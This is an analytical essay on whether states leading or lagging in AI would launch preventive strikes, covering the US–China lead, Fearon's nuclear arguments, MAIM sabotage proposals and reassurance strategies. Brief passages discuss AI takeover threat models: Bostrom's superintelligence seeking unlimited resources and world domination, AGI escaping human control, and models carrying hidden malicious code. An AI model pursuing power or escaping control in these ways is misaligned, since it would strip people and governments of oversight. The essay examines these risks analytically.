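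Domestic politics and norms against aggression probably affect how much risk a government will accept, but they are poor guides to which governments attacked. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* concluded in 1992 that preventive war had been the preferred response of declining authoritarian leaders and that no democracy had ever started one. Yet authoritarian Germany held back in 1905 and the Soviet Union did so in 1969, while the democracies in the table attacked Iraq and Iran. Those targets were much weaker than their attackers, so they were not the kind of rising challenger the argument was about. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, names moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Fear of condemnation also helped to restrain India. In 2007 George W. Bush refused Israel's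 request that the United States bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. Israel then bombed the reactor, and few leaders condemned it.

### Three hard cases

Germany in 1914 is the hardest case for the explanation that states hold back when they expect a war to do them great harm. Bethmann knew that he was risking a world war. He may have been betting on a less damaging outcome, but an explanation that allows for such bets can fit almost any decision. Uncertainty should also have restrained him, since nobody could show that a stronger Russia would attack. Germany had few peaceful ways left to slow its decline, and that explains the decision better.

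The 1930s fit the explanation that states hold back when they expect a large war. But France expected a large war over the Rhineland in 1936 partly because its intelligence had exaggerated German strength. Its restraint was therefore partly the result of a mistake, and better information might have made an attack more likely. Some British and French ministers thought they could live with a stronger Germany, but Daladier gave way without believing it. Britain rearmed instead of attacking, but this did not keep the peace either, because it gave Hitler a reason to hurry.

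Most of the explanations would have predicted restraint in February 2026. Iran was further from a bomb than it had been eight months earlier, and talks were still under way. Only the expectation of light losses clearly favoured an attack. That expectation would also encourage a government that only wanted to take advantage of a weak enemy, so it doesn't show that the motive was preventive.

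## Would a state ahead in AI attack to keep its lead?

In late 2026 the United States is between three and eight months ahead of China in AI. It had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to prolong that monopoly. It might be more willing to defend an AI lead by force if it expected AI to bring more power than the bomb did, or if AI let it attack with fewer losses.

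### How large the lead is

Researchers usually measure the lead as the time between an American model first reaching a test score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did it in May 2026 for DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model at the time.

Other researchers compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a rough guide to the national gap. The British government's AI Security Institute compared them on cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) compared them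 on general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese models, general ability | 2023–25 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Closed and open-weight models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
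| Closed and open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

The gap changes from week to week. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. A month later it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an open-weight model's lag does not always reflect its country's position.

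The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In July 2026 an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat the top American models in one set of coding tests, a result that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described as resetting the race overnight. But a week later, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

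All these figures describe publicly available models. Companies may have stronger ones they haven't released, so neither government can be sure how large the lead is.

### Whether the gap will widen

Developers already use AI to help build better AI. If this speeds up research, the leader benefits first. Suppose AI triples the pace of research once it passes some threshold, and China reaches that threshold seven months after the United States. In those seven months, American researchers make as much progress as they used to make in 21. China then speeds up too and stays seven months behind, but that gap now represents three times as much progress as before.

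The gap in months would also grow if China lacked the computing power to get the full benefit. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that China's lag could reach nine months. He pointed to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one.

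There are also reasons to expect the gap to stay small. A follower can copy published methods, steal secrets or distil the leader's models, all of which take fewer resources than rediscovering everything. UK AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk.

AI may also speed up research less than the example assumes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards, and the models did worst at tasks that needed judgement, such as designing informative experiments. Full automation of research therefore looks some way off, although AI could speed up researchers' work considerably without replacing them.

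Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters more for preventive war than its size, because the leader thinks its chance to attack is running out only if it expects its rival to catch up.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The case for expecting a leading state to attack depends on what that state would lose if its rival caught up. Some writers think it would lose a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. He asked whether a project with such an advantage would use it to create a single world authority, and treated the American nuclear monopoly as a rough precedent.

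Bostrom thought the United States could have tried to create such an authority in two ways. It could have built many more bombs, threatened to destroy the nuclear industry of any country that started one, and attacked if the threat failed. Or it could have offered to give up its own bombs to a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell's proposals and the Baruch Plan show that people were considering versions of both at the time.

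Bostrom gave several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. Governments rarely stake everything on a small chance of gaining much more, and they often accept moral limits on what they will do. They may not know how strong their position is, their members may disagree, and taking over the world would bring heavy losses. Bostrom thought these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI much less. It might want resources without limit, judge its chances accurately, have no internal factions and find a way to win with few losses.

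Much of this concerns an AI acting for itself. If a government controls the AI, its ministers still have ordinary human reasons for caution, and they would still face Eisenhower's question of what to do with a defeated country. But Bostrom's points about knowledge and the losses from war do apply to governments. An AI that forecast a war's outcome well could remove some of the doubt that has restrained leaders, and one that let a state win with few losses would remove a stronger reason for restraint.

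Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as American superiority over Iraq in 1991. He thought such a lead could even overcome nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and swarms of tiny drones would disable missiles.

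Karl Mueller, who also led the RAND study *Striking First*, groups such claims into four kinds in a paper for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). AGI might provide military and cyber power that nobody could resist, defences against even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, or tools for manipulating an opponent's politics. A leading state would not need all four, because near-perfect defences alone would let it attack with little fear of retaliation.

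### Fighting to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash set aside whether AGI is coming. They assume that rapid progress continues and ask how the variables that affect the risk of preventive war would apply. They conclude that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is unlikely, but more likely than a war to prevent one.

The historical cases suggest some reasons for this ranking. Before anyone has AGI, an attacker has to guess that its rival will build it first and that it will matter as much as people say. A state with AGI has seen what the technology can do. It may also have better weapons and defences, so it would expect less harm from a war.

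A state that is behind also has a good alternative to war, because it can copy the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use. A state with a monopoly can guard its secrets and restrict chip sales, but neither is likely to keep a determined rival out for long.

There is also a case for the opposite ranking. A state whose monopoly ends loses an advantage but may remain very secure, while a state facing a rival's monopoly may fear for its survival, as Begin did when he considered an Iraqi bomb. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether leaders in the state with AGI would find equality tolerable.

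If its lead were no longer than those measured so far, the monopolist would also have less than a year to recognise that it had AGI, decide on war and prepare an attack. AGI might be harder to recognise than a nuclear bomb, because it could arrive through many small improvements, with no single event like a nuclear test.

### Fearon on nuclear retaliation

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state escape nuclear retaliation. His bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack, but he sees little reason for a state to attack over AGI.

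Fearon begins with how nuclear weapons changed what makes a country secure. A state once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it, so a country's security depended on its size, wealth and allies. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of the United States' and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States is already far stronger than North Korea and still can't make it disarm. If AGI gave a country a similar advantage in wealth and conventional arms over another nuclear power, Fearon would expect it to face similar limits.

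To attack safely, the leader would need AGI to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or to stop nearly all of those the rival fired in return.

A disarming attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could test the operation in realistic conditions. The rival could add decoys and make some decisions by tossing a coin, and the attacker would lack the information to predict those decisions, however intelligent its AI was. A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. The rival could also protect its most important systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks.

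An attacker would need near-perfect reliability to destroy a rival's whole arsenal. If the rival has 300 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5 per cent. Raising the success rate to 99.9 per cent raises that chance to about 74 per cent, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one warhead survives.

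Fearon thinks perfect defence would be harder still. The rival could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or surround real warheads with decoys. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or send them into the attacker's ports on underwater drones. Worry about American missile defences seems to be part of why Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

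This leaves a leader with real but limited advantages. It could defeat countries without nuclear weapons, or help an army seize land that a nuclear rival did not consider vital. If it threatened something the rival did consider vital, the rival could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction, because the weaker side can win if it is willing to run a greater risk. He concludes that getting AGI first would not give a state enough leverage to justify panic or war. He worries more about AGI helping small groups make biological weapons.

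### Objections to Fearon

Fearon treats a disarming attack and a perfect defence separately, but a leader could combine imperfect versions of both. In the example above, suppose the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the launchers and its defences stop nine out of ten surviving warheads. Its chance of not being hit is again about 74 per cent. That is still a terrible gamble, but neither technology has to be nearly as good as it would have to be alone.

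Timing is a larger problem. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more effective against nuclear forces as they are now deployed, and that being able to disable a rival's command systems could greatly help a conventional attack in the short run. He expects the rival to adapt by hiding its weapons better and improving its communications. But new submarines and launchers take years to build, and a state that alone had AGI would be most tempted to attack in the first few months.

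Leaders may also be wrong about what AGI can do. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so they could attack if they wrongly believed it had made them invincible. Fearon thinks leaders would be cautious because they could not test a disarming strike. Germany's leaders went to war in 1914 on a plan that nobody could test, but they expected at worst to lose a war. If a disarming strike failed, retaliation could destroy the attacker's cities within hours. No state has yet tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival by force.

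Fearon's argument also deals mainly with conquest and coercion. To keep a monopoly on AGI, a leader might only have to wreck its rival's data centres in a preventive strike like Israel's raid on Osirak, and the rival might not risk nuclear war over them. But the rival might think that losing its AI programme would mean permanent subjection. The more powerful both sides believed AGI to be, the more reason the leader would have to attack, but the rival would also run more risk to resist.

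The most sweeping objection is that nobody can know what a superintelligence could do. Fearon concedes he has no answer to a machine that could control the minds of a rival's leaders. But he thinks such powers are fanciful, and that if they were possible, people couldn't trust even their own government with them. He prefers to ask what AGI could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict events that depend on information it lacks.

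Fearon's argument is persuasive if the lead is short and the rival takes care to protect its nuclear forces. It would be less reassuring if one state kept a monopoly for several years, because that state's sensors and defences could then improve together while its rival struggled to keep up.

### Turning AGI into power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. Sometimes this might not work at all.

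He describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. AGI could increase economic growth, give a state more influence over information or provide new military capabilities. It could also escape human control or cause political upheaval, either of which might weaken the country that built it.

Fearon argues that if AGI designed an excellent swarm of drones, for example, people would still have to build factories, agree on budgets, train units and settle thousands of small disputes between organisations. Mueller likewise assumes that large economies and armed forces would take more than a few years to adopt AGI. Private companies build the leading models in the United States, and Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt that the US government can control what those companies produce.

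If AGI is slow to produce military power, the leader has more reason to attack its rival, but an attack is also less promising. Suppose that the leader needs three years to turn AGI into military dominance, and its rival is seven months behind. To finish before the rival has AGI, the leader would have to delay it by almost two and a half years, which is longer than the Pentagon's highest estimate of the delay from bombing Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025. The leader would also have to attack at the start of the three years, when AGI had done little to improve its forces.

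AGI might shorten the time a state needs to exploit it by designing factories, running robots and planning logistics. If exploiting it took three months, the leader could become dominant before its rival caught up, and would not need to attack just to gain time. So the leader has the strongest motive to attack a rival's AI programme when AGI is very valuable but takes the leader longer to exploit than it takes the rival to copy.

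Stokes does not rule out force. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends talks with China, whose leader agreed with Trump in May 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI. Similar planning in the 1960s did not lead to an attack on China's nuclear programme.

### Reasons for restraint that carry over

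In the historical cases, the best predictor of whether leaders attacked was how much harm they expected their own side to suffer. The United States decided not to attack the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, when Soviet forces could do far less damage to American cities than China could today. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and can reach the American mainland. Unless AI greatly weakens China's ability to retaliate, this is a strong reason to expect the United States to show restraint again.

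The United States can also protect its lead peacefully, because it has far more AI computing power than China and can restrict China's access to advanced chips. If American leaders believe they can out-build China, war should look less necessary to them, at least while they think the policy is working. The belief that the United States could outspend the Soviet Union had this effect in 1950.

An attack on China's AI industry would probably only delay it. Robert Johnson expected the same of a strike on China's nuclear plants. Bombs could destroy data centres and chip factories, but many of the people who know how to build AI would survive, and China would have a much stronger reason to rebuild in secret. Many data centres also do civilian work, so the damage would spread well beyond any military programme.

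An attack would not destroy all of a rival's AI, because anyone can already download some models, and copies would survive the destruction of the company that made them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which one such model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each.

Uncertainty is a less dependable reason for restraint. A leading state that can't see its rival's private models may doubt that an attack is necessary, but it may also assume the worst, as American leaders did about Iraq in 2003. If China could hide its progress, the United States might attack a programme that was further behind than it feared.

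### Where an AI lead may be different

A state ahead in AI may be able to slow its rival without starting an open war. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and the manipulation of people or software among the possible methods, and notes that the victim may struggle to prove who was responsible. Israel and the United States used similar methods against Iran for years before they bombed it. So the rarity of preventive war is a poor guide to how often a state ahead in AI would use sabotage.

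AI could make such attacks harder to trace and reduce the attacker's losses. An army that expects to lose thousands of soldiers needs a good chance of success before it invades. But Mueller points out that if a government would lose very little by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even when it will probably fail. The leading state might try hundreds of cyberattacks, hoping that a few would corrupt a training run or damage a power supply. The greatest danger would be that the rival mistook one of them for the start of a larger attack, or retaliated with missiles.

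The second difference is that an AI lead might keep growing. The American nuclear monopoly would end once the Soviet Union built a bomb, but AI that speeds up research could carry the leader further ahead. That would remove the motive for preventive war, but a large and growing lead could also create an opportunity. The leader might attack because it expected to win easily and wanted to remove a hostile government, as the United States and Israel seem to have done in Iran in February 2026.

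The harm a state expects to suffer from starting a war could also fall quickly, as it did for attacking Iran in 2024. China's nuclear forces are a far stronger deterrent than Iran's allies and missiles were, and Fearon gives good reasons to think they will remain one. But if the United States learned to track mobile launchers and submarines reliably, or to disable the systems that control them, its past restraint would be a much weaker guide to what it would do next. It might have the strongest reason to keep such a breakthrough secret, since China could respond by changing how it deployed its weapons.

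## Would a state behind in AI attack to stop the leader?

Even if a leading state never uses force to protect its lead, its rival may attack. If China expected American AI to make the United States unbeatable within a few years, China would be the declining state. Today it could attack American data centres and, as a last resort, American cities. A far more capable American AI might take away both options, so China would lose its chance to attack once that AI could protect itself. If China took the lead instead, the United States would face the same choice.

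An American promise to leave China alone would not solve this, because nobody could enforce the promise once the balance of power had shifted. This commitment problem is more severe than the one between Tarvia and Ostrel, because a government that expected the leader to overthrow it might attack despite terrible odds. Lindley's list of wars includes weak attackers, which suggests that being weaker would not necessarily stop such a government.

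Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, which would give the weaker side a reason to stay calm. Burdette and Demelash think a war to prevent an AGI monopoly is less likely than a war to preserve one. But a government could still attack out of fear if it believed an American lead was much more decisive than it was.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every state would expect this, none should try.

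A rival might start with covert sabotage, corrupting a training run so that the leader spent months producing a faulty model. If the project continued, the rival could launch cyberattacks on the leader's data centres, and finally destroy them or their power supply with missiles.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea that a state behind in AI might attack to stop the leader. They argue that American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. They also think current AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

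MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating after an attack as nuclear deterrence does, so the saboteur can stay anonymous. Most such attacks would be preventive strikes, although Hendrycks and Khoja call them preemption and compare them to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that they expected MAIM to become the default as governments recognized the possibility. The second version is easier to defend, because Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most leading AI companies are planning for AI that designs its own successors, the activity MAIM is mainly meant to deter. They also concede that people don't yet widely see building superintelligence as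 a grave escalation.

### Whether a rival could see the danger coming

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a state with poor intelligence on its rival might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit.

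Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more optimistic about what spies could find. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American companies could keep its spies out. But he adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so they might have good information about an American project and still not think it dangerous until it was too late.

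An attack is most likely if AI improves at an intermediate speed, so that the leader is pulling away but the rival can still see it happening. If AI improved itself very quickly, China might not notice in time to act, though Delaney thinks a rise to superintelligence over months or years would probably leave time for a response. If AI improved slowly, China could copy each advance and might never fall far enough behind to need to attack.

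Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on ways to check each other's work, such as AI-assisted inspections of data centres and devices that confirm where chips are. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but misjudging a project does more harm when states have a policy of sabotaging dangerous ones. An AI programme would be even harder to judge than Iraq's nuclear programme was in 2003, because the same data centre can train a military system or an office assistant.

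### How much time sabotage would gain

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter a determined leader. If a state would lose its programme whether it gave in to the threat or was sabotaged, it might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, likewise argued that the attack would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

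Whether the delay would help the rival depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and a corrupted training run sets it back two. It is still five months ahead, and now knows to check its runs more carefully. The rival would need several more successes to draw level, each probably harder than the last. To stop the leader for years, the rival would have to destroy a large share of the leader's chips or power supply, which is much closer to war.

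Sabotage could have a longer effect if it damaged trust. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. American generals might then hesitate to let those models run weapons. The leader would still have the most capable AI but would be slower to turn it into military power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop the race. A rival could push the leader towards safer methods by particularly threatening projects that use the most dangerous ones. The leader would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored repeated warnings and protected its project anyway, others would have good evidence of its intentions.

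That last step is risky, because a state might protect its data centres only to keep out thieves. Moving them underground or spreading their computing over many sites would also take years. A rival that saw this happening might attack before the construction was finished, just as Barak wanted to attack Iran before Fordow entered a "zone of immunity". Hendrycks and Khoja recognise the danger and advise states to avoid protective measures that others could see as a drastic escalation. But following this advice would leave the leader's most valuable projects exposed to a hostile government, and its companies exposed to criminals as well.

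The comparison with Iran looks worse now than it did in September 2025. The bombing that June left inspectors unable to track Iran's uranium, and a larger war followed. Large data centres would be harder to hide than a few hundred kilograms of uranium, but a government that had lost one would have good reason to be more secretive about the next.

### Where the red line lies

A threat deters best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. Companies already use AI to help with research, so a project could approach this line gradually. Delaney points out that the leader could add computing power and automate tasks in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Abecassis worries instead that recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before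 anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years.

They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace without Russia being sure what would get one shot down.

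These comparisons only partly answer the objection. Everyone can see a blackout or a jet over Poland, and the doubt is about how the other side will react. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* gives the example of Taiwan. The United States does not say whether it would defend the island, but everyone would recognise a Chinese invasion. Two of the paper's conditions for deterrence are that a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and that the other side can monitor the line. Automated research does not clearly meet either condition, because governments could disagree about whether it had begun.

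Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early acts of sabotage could show the leader that it had gone too far. This conflicts with the advantage of staying anonymous. Stuxnet did its damage unnoticed, so Iran couldn't learn from it what to stop doing. To send a message, a saboteur has to let the victim know that the damage was deliberate, and probably who did it, which would let the victim retaliate.

### Delaney's estimate

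Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

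These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them change the result considerably. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. His figures also imply a chance of about one in six that China would do serious damage to American AI and the United States would refuse to back down. Not every such case would end in war, but they would include many of the most dangerous ones.

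Delaney is more hopeful about a bargain. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack over it, China might also accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI. The United States would find such a deal much easier to accept than sabotage by a rival that was itself racing ahead.

He treats whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question. Someone who considers nuclear war the greatest danger would want to avoid these confrontations, while those who think a hurried superintelligence would probably escape human control might accept some risk of war to slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja take the risk of losing control seriously and argue that it would alarm even the leader's allies.

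### Proposals to bomb data centres

In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes also considered the reverse case, in which a surprise breakthrough puts China ahead of the United States. He suggested that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also listed military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including before China had finished developing it.

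CNAS lists bombing China as an option but does not recommend it. It recommends the exercise on how to intervene, tracking how close each country is to AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes did want officials to study whether strikes would be feasible, which targets and weapons they would involve, and what intelligence would justify them, and to consider the risk of a general war.

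William Hartung, an arms analyst at the American watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centres over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". His warning about war between nuclear powers is a strong argument against a strike but a weaker one against studying the option. A careful study might well convince officials not to attack, as Robert Johnson's study of China's nuclear plants seems to have done in 1964.

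Open talk of bombing Chinese data centres could alarm China and make it more likely to attack first. In 1954, some American officials wanted to reassure Moscow to reduce the risk of a Soviet attack. The United States also has more to lose if data centres become normal targets, because it has far more AI computing power than China.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that a much weaker state can reach such buildings. But Iran was already at war, so the attack, like the wartime raids on nuclear plants, is poor evidence of what a state at peace would do to stop a rival's AI.

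### Making an attack less attractive

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for discouraging a preventive attack: denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making an attack unlikely to work. A state could keep copies of its models in several places, or spread its computing power so that losing one site matters less. Punishment means threatening to retaliate. Reassurance means convincing the rival that it will be safe if it does not attack.

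The leader in an AI race can try to prevent an attack through denial, punishment or reassurance, but each has a weakness. Denial can give the rival a reason to attack before the leader's protection is finished. Threatening punishment works badly against a government that already expects to be destroyed, because it has little left to lose. Reassurance avoids both problems, but the rival has to believe that the leader will keep its promise even if it becomes far more powerful.

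In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way to make it matter less who gets AGI first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Their model is the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry stabilised after both superpowers gained second-strike capability, or nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Neither then had to panic over every advance by the other. A state that expected to ride out a rival's AGI would likewise have much less reason to attack.

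Frelinger and Mueller don't offer a plan to win the race or slow it down, so their strategy is easier for American companies to accept than MAIM, which threatens the most ambitious projects. RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it was better at withstanding the technology's failures. If leaders believed this, they would see coming second more as a setback than as a final defeat.

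But American resilience would calm the United States more than China. Defences against AI-enabled weapons could alarm China if they also weakened its ability to retaliate, as American missile defences seem to have alarmed Russia. The strategy would do most for peace if each country could withstand the other's AGI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* comes closer to this by proposing mutual restraint and assurance alongside resilience.

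### How a leader could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling". They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States would probably win could be extremely damaging. Restraint would not require the United States to stop building powerful AI. They note that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war against the Soviet Union.

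The most familiar way to make a promise believable is to arrange to suffer if you break it. A president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest give two reasons this might not be enough.

They first describe the power shift problem. A penalty that deters the United States today may not deter it after AI has transformed its position. If it agreed to forfeit $1 trillion for attacking China, it would be risking roughly 3 per cent of its current annual output. If AI made its economy ten times larger, the same sum would be about 0.3 per cent, and dominating the world might seem worth far more. A damaged reputation would also matter less, because other states could do little to punish a country that no longer needed their cooperation. American voters might not mind a broken promise to a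 foreign adversary if they thought they had gained from it.

An aggressive US government could make the same promises as a peaceful one, then break them once it was strong enough. China could not rely on promises to tell the two apart unless breaking them carried a penalty larger than everything an aggressive government expected to gain. It is hard to think of such a penalty that Congress would accept.

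The other difficulty, which they call the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Formal models of signalling usually assume that a state has fixed aims which its rival can't see, so an honest signal now also reveals what the state will want later. But elections bring in new leaders, and power can change the people who hold it. China could be sure that the current US president was peaceful and still fear the next one. Iran experienced this in 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that Obama had made.

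Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which are actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible, whatever a later president wanted. The strongest versions may need technology that does not yet exist. Delaney discusses a related idea, in which the United States would design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without this rule. China would need a way to check that the AI had this rule and that no secret model lacked it. The United States would also give up an option it might want in a war that China had started.

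### Why doubt makes restraint easier to show

Patell and Guest think full reassurance may be impossible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Real governments are unlikely to be so sure. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it against them.

Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage from AI and use it against China. It puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 50 per cent, the chance that the United States would get it if so at 50 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then use it against China at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a 15 per cent risk, so China would attack. To bring the risk down to 10 per cent, the United States would only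 have to reduce the last estimate from 60 to 40 per cent. If China were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, that estimate would have to fall to 10 per cent.

Imperfect promises might therefore be enough to prevent a war. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that no state can fully trust a rival with superintelligence, but peace may require much less trust than that. The promises also might not have to last for ever. If China expected to catch up within a few years, it would need to trust the United States only until then.

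Uncertainty can also make war more likely, as it did over Iraq. It makes a Chinese attack less likely only if China thinks the danger is moderate and the United States gives it some reason to lower that estimate. American boasts about dominating the world through AI would raise the estimate, even if such dominance were impossible.

Private AI companies make it harder for the United States to reassure China. China may doubt that the American government can control them, or it may see them as an arm of the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as a sign of American national power. American military contracts with AI companies give China more reason to see the companies as an arm of the state.

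### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for AI talks in May 2026 and planned to discuss the subject again in Washington in September. Stokes said earlier that month that he did not expect a breakthrough, and that the best likely result was for both sides to call the talks constructive.

Such talks have some support in China. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published an argument that AI safety should be an important topic whenever the two countries' leaders meet, because accidents and misuse in one country can spread to others. These shared dangers are easier to discuss than the balance of power, since neither side has to admit it fears the other.

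A treaty limiting AGI would be much harder. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is a poor fit for the technology and suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. Even without a treaty, a government with a working line of communication to its rival could ask about a failed training run or a damaged data centre before deciding that the rival had attacked.
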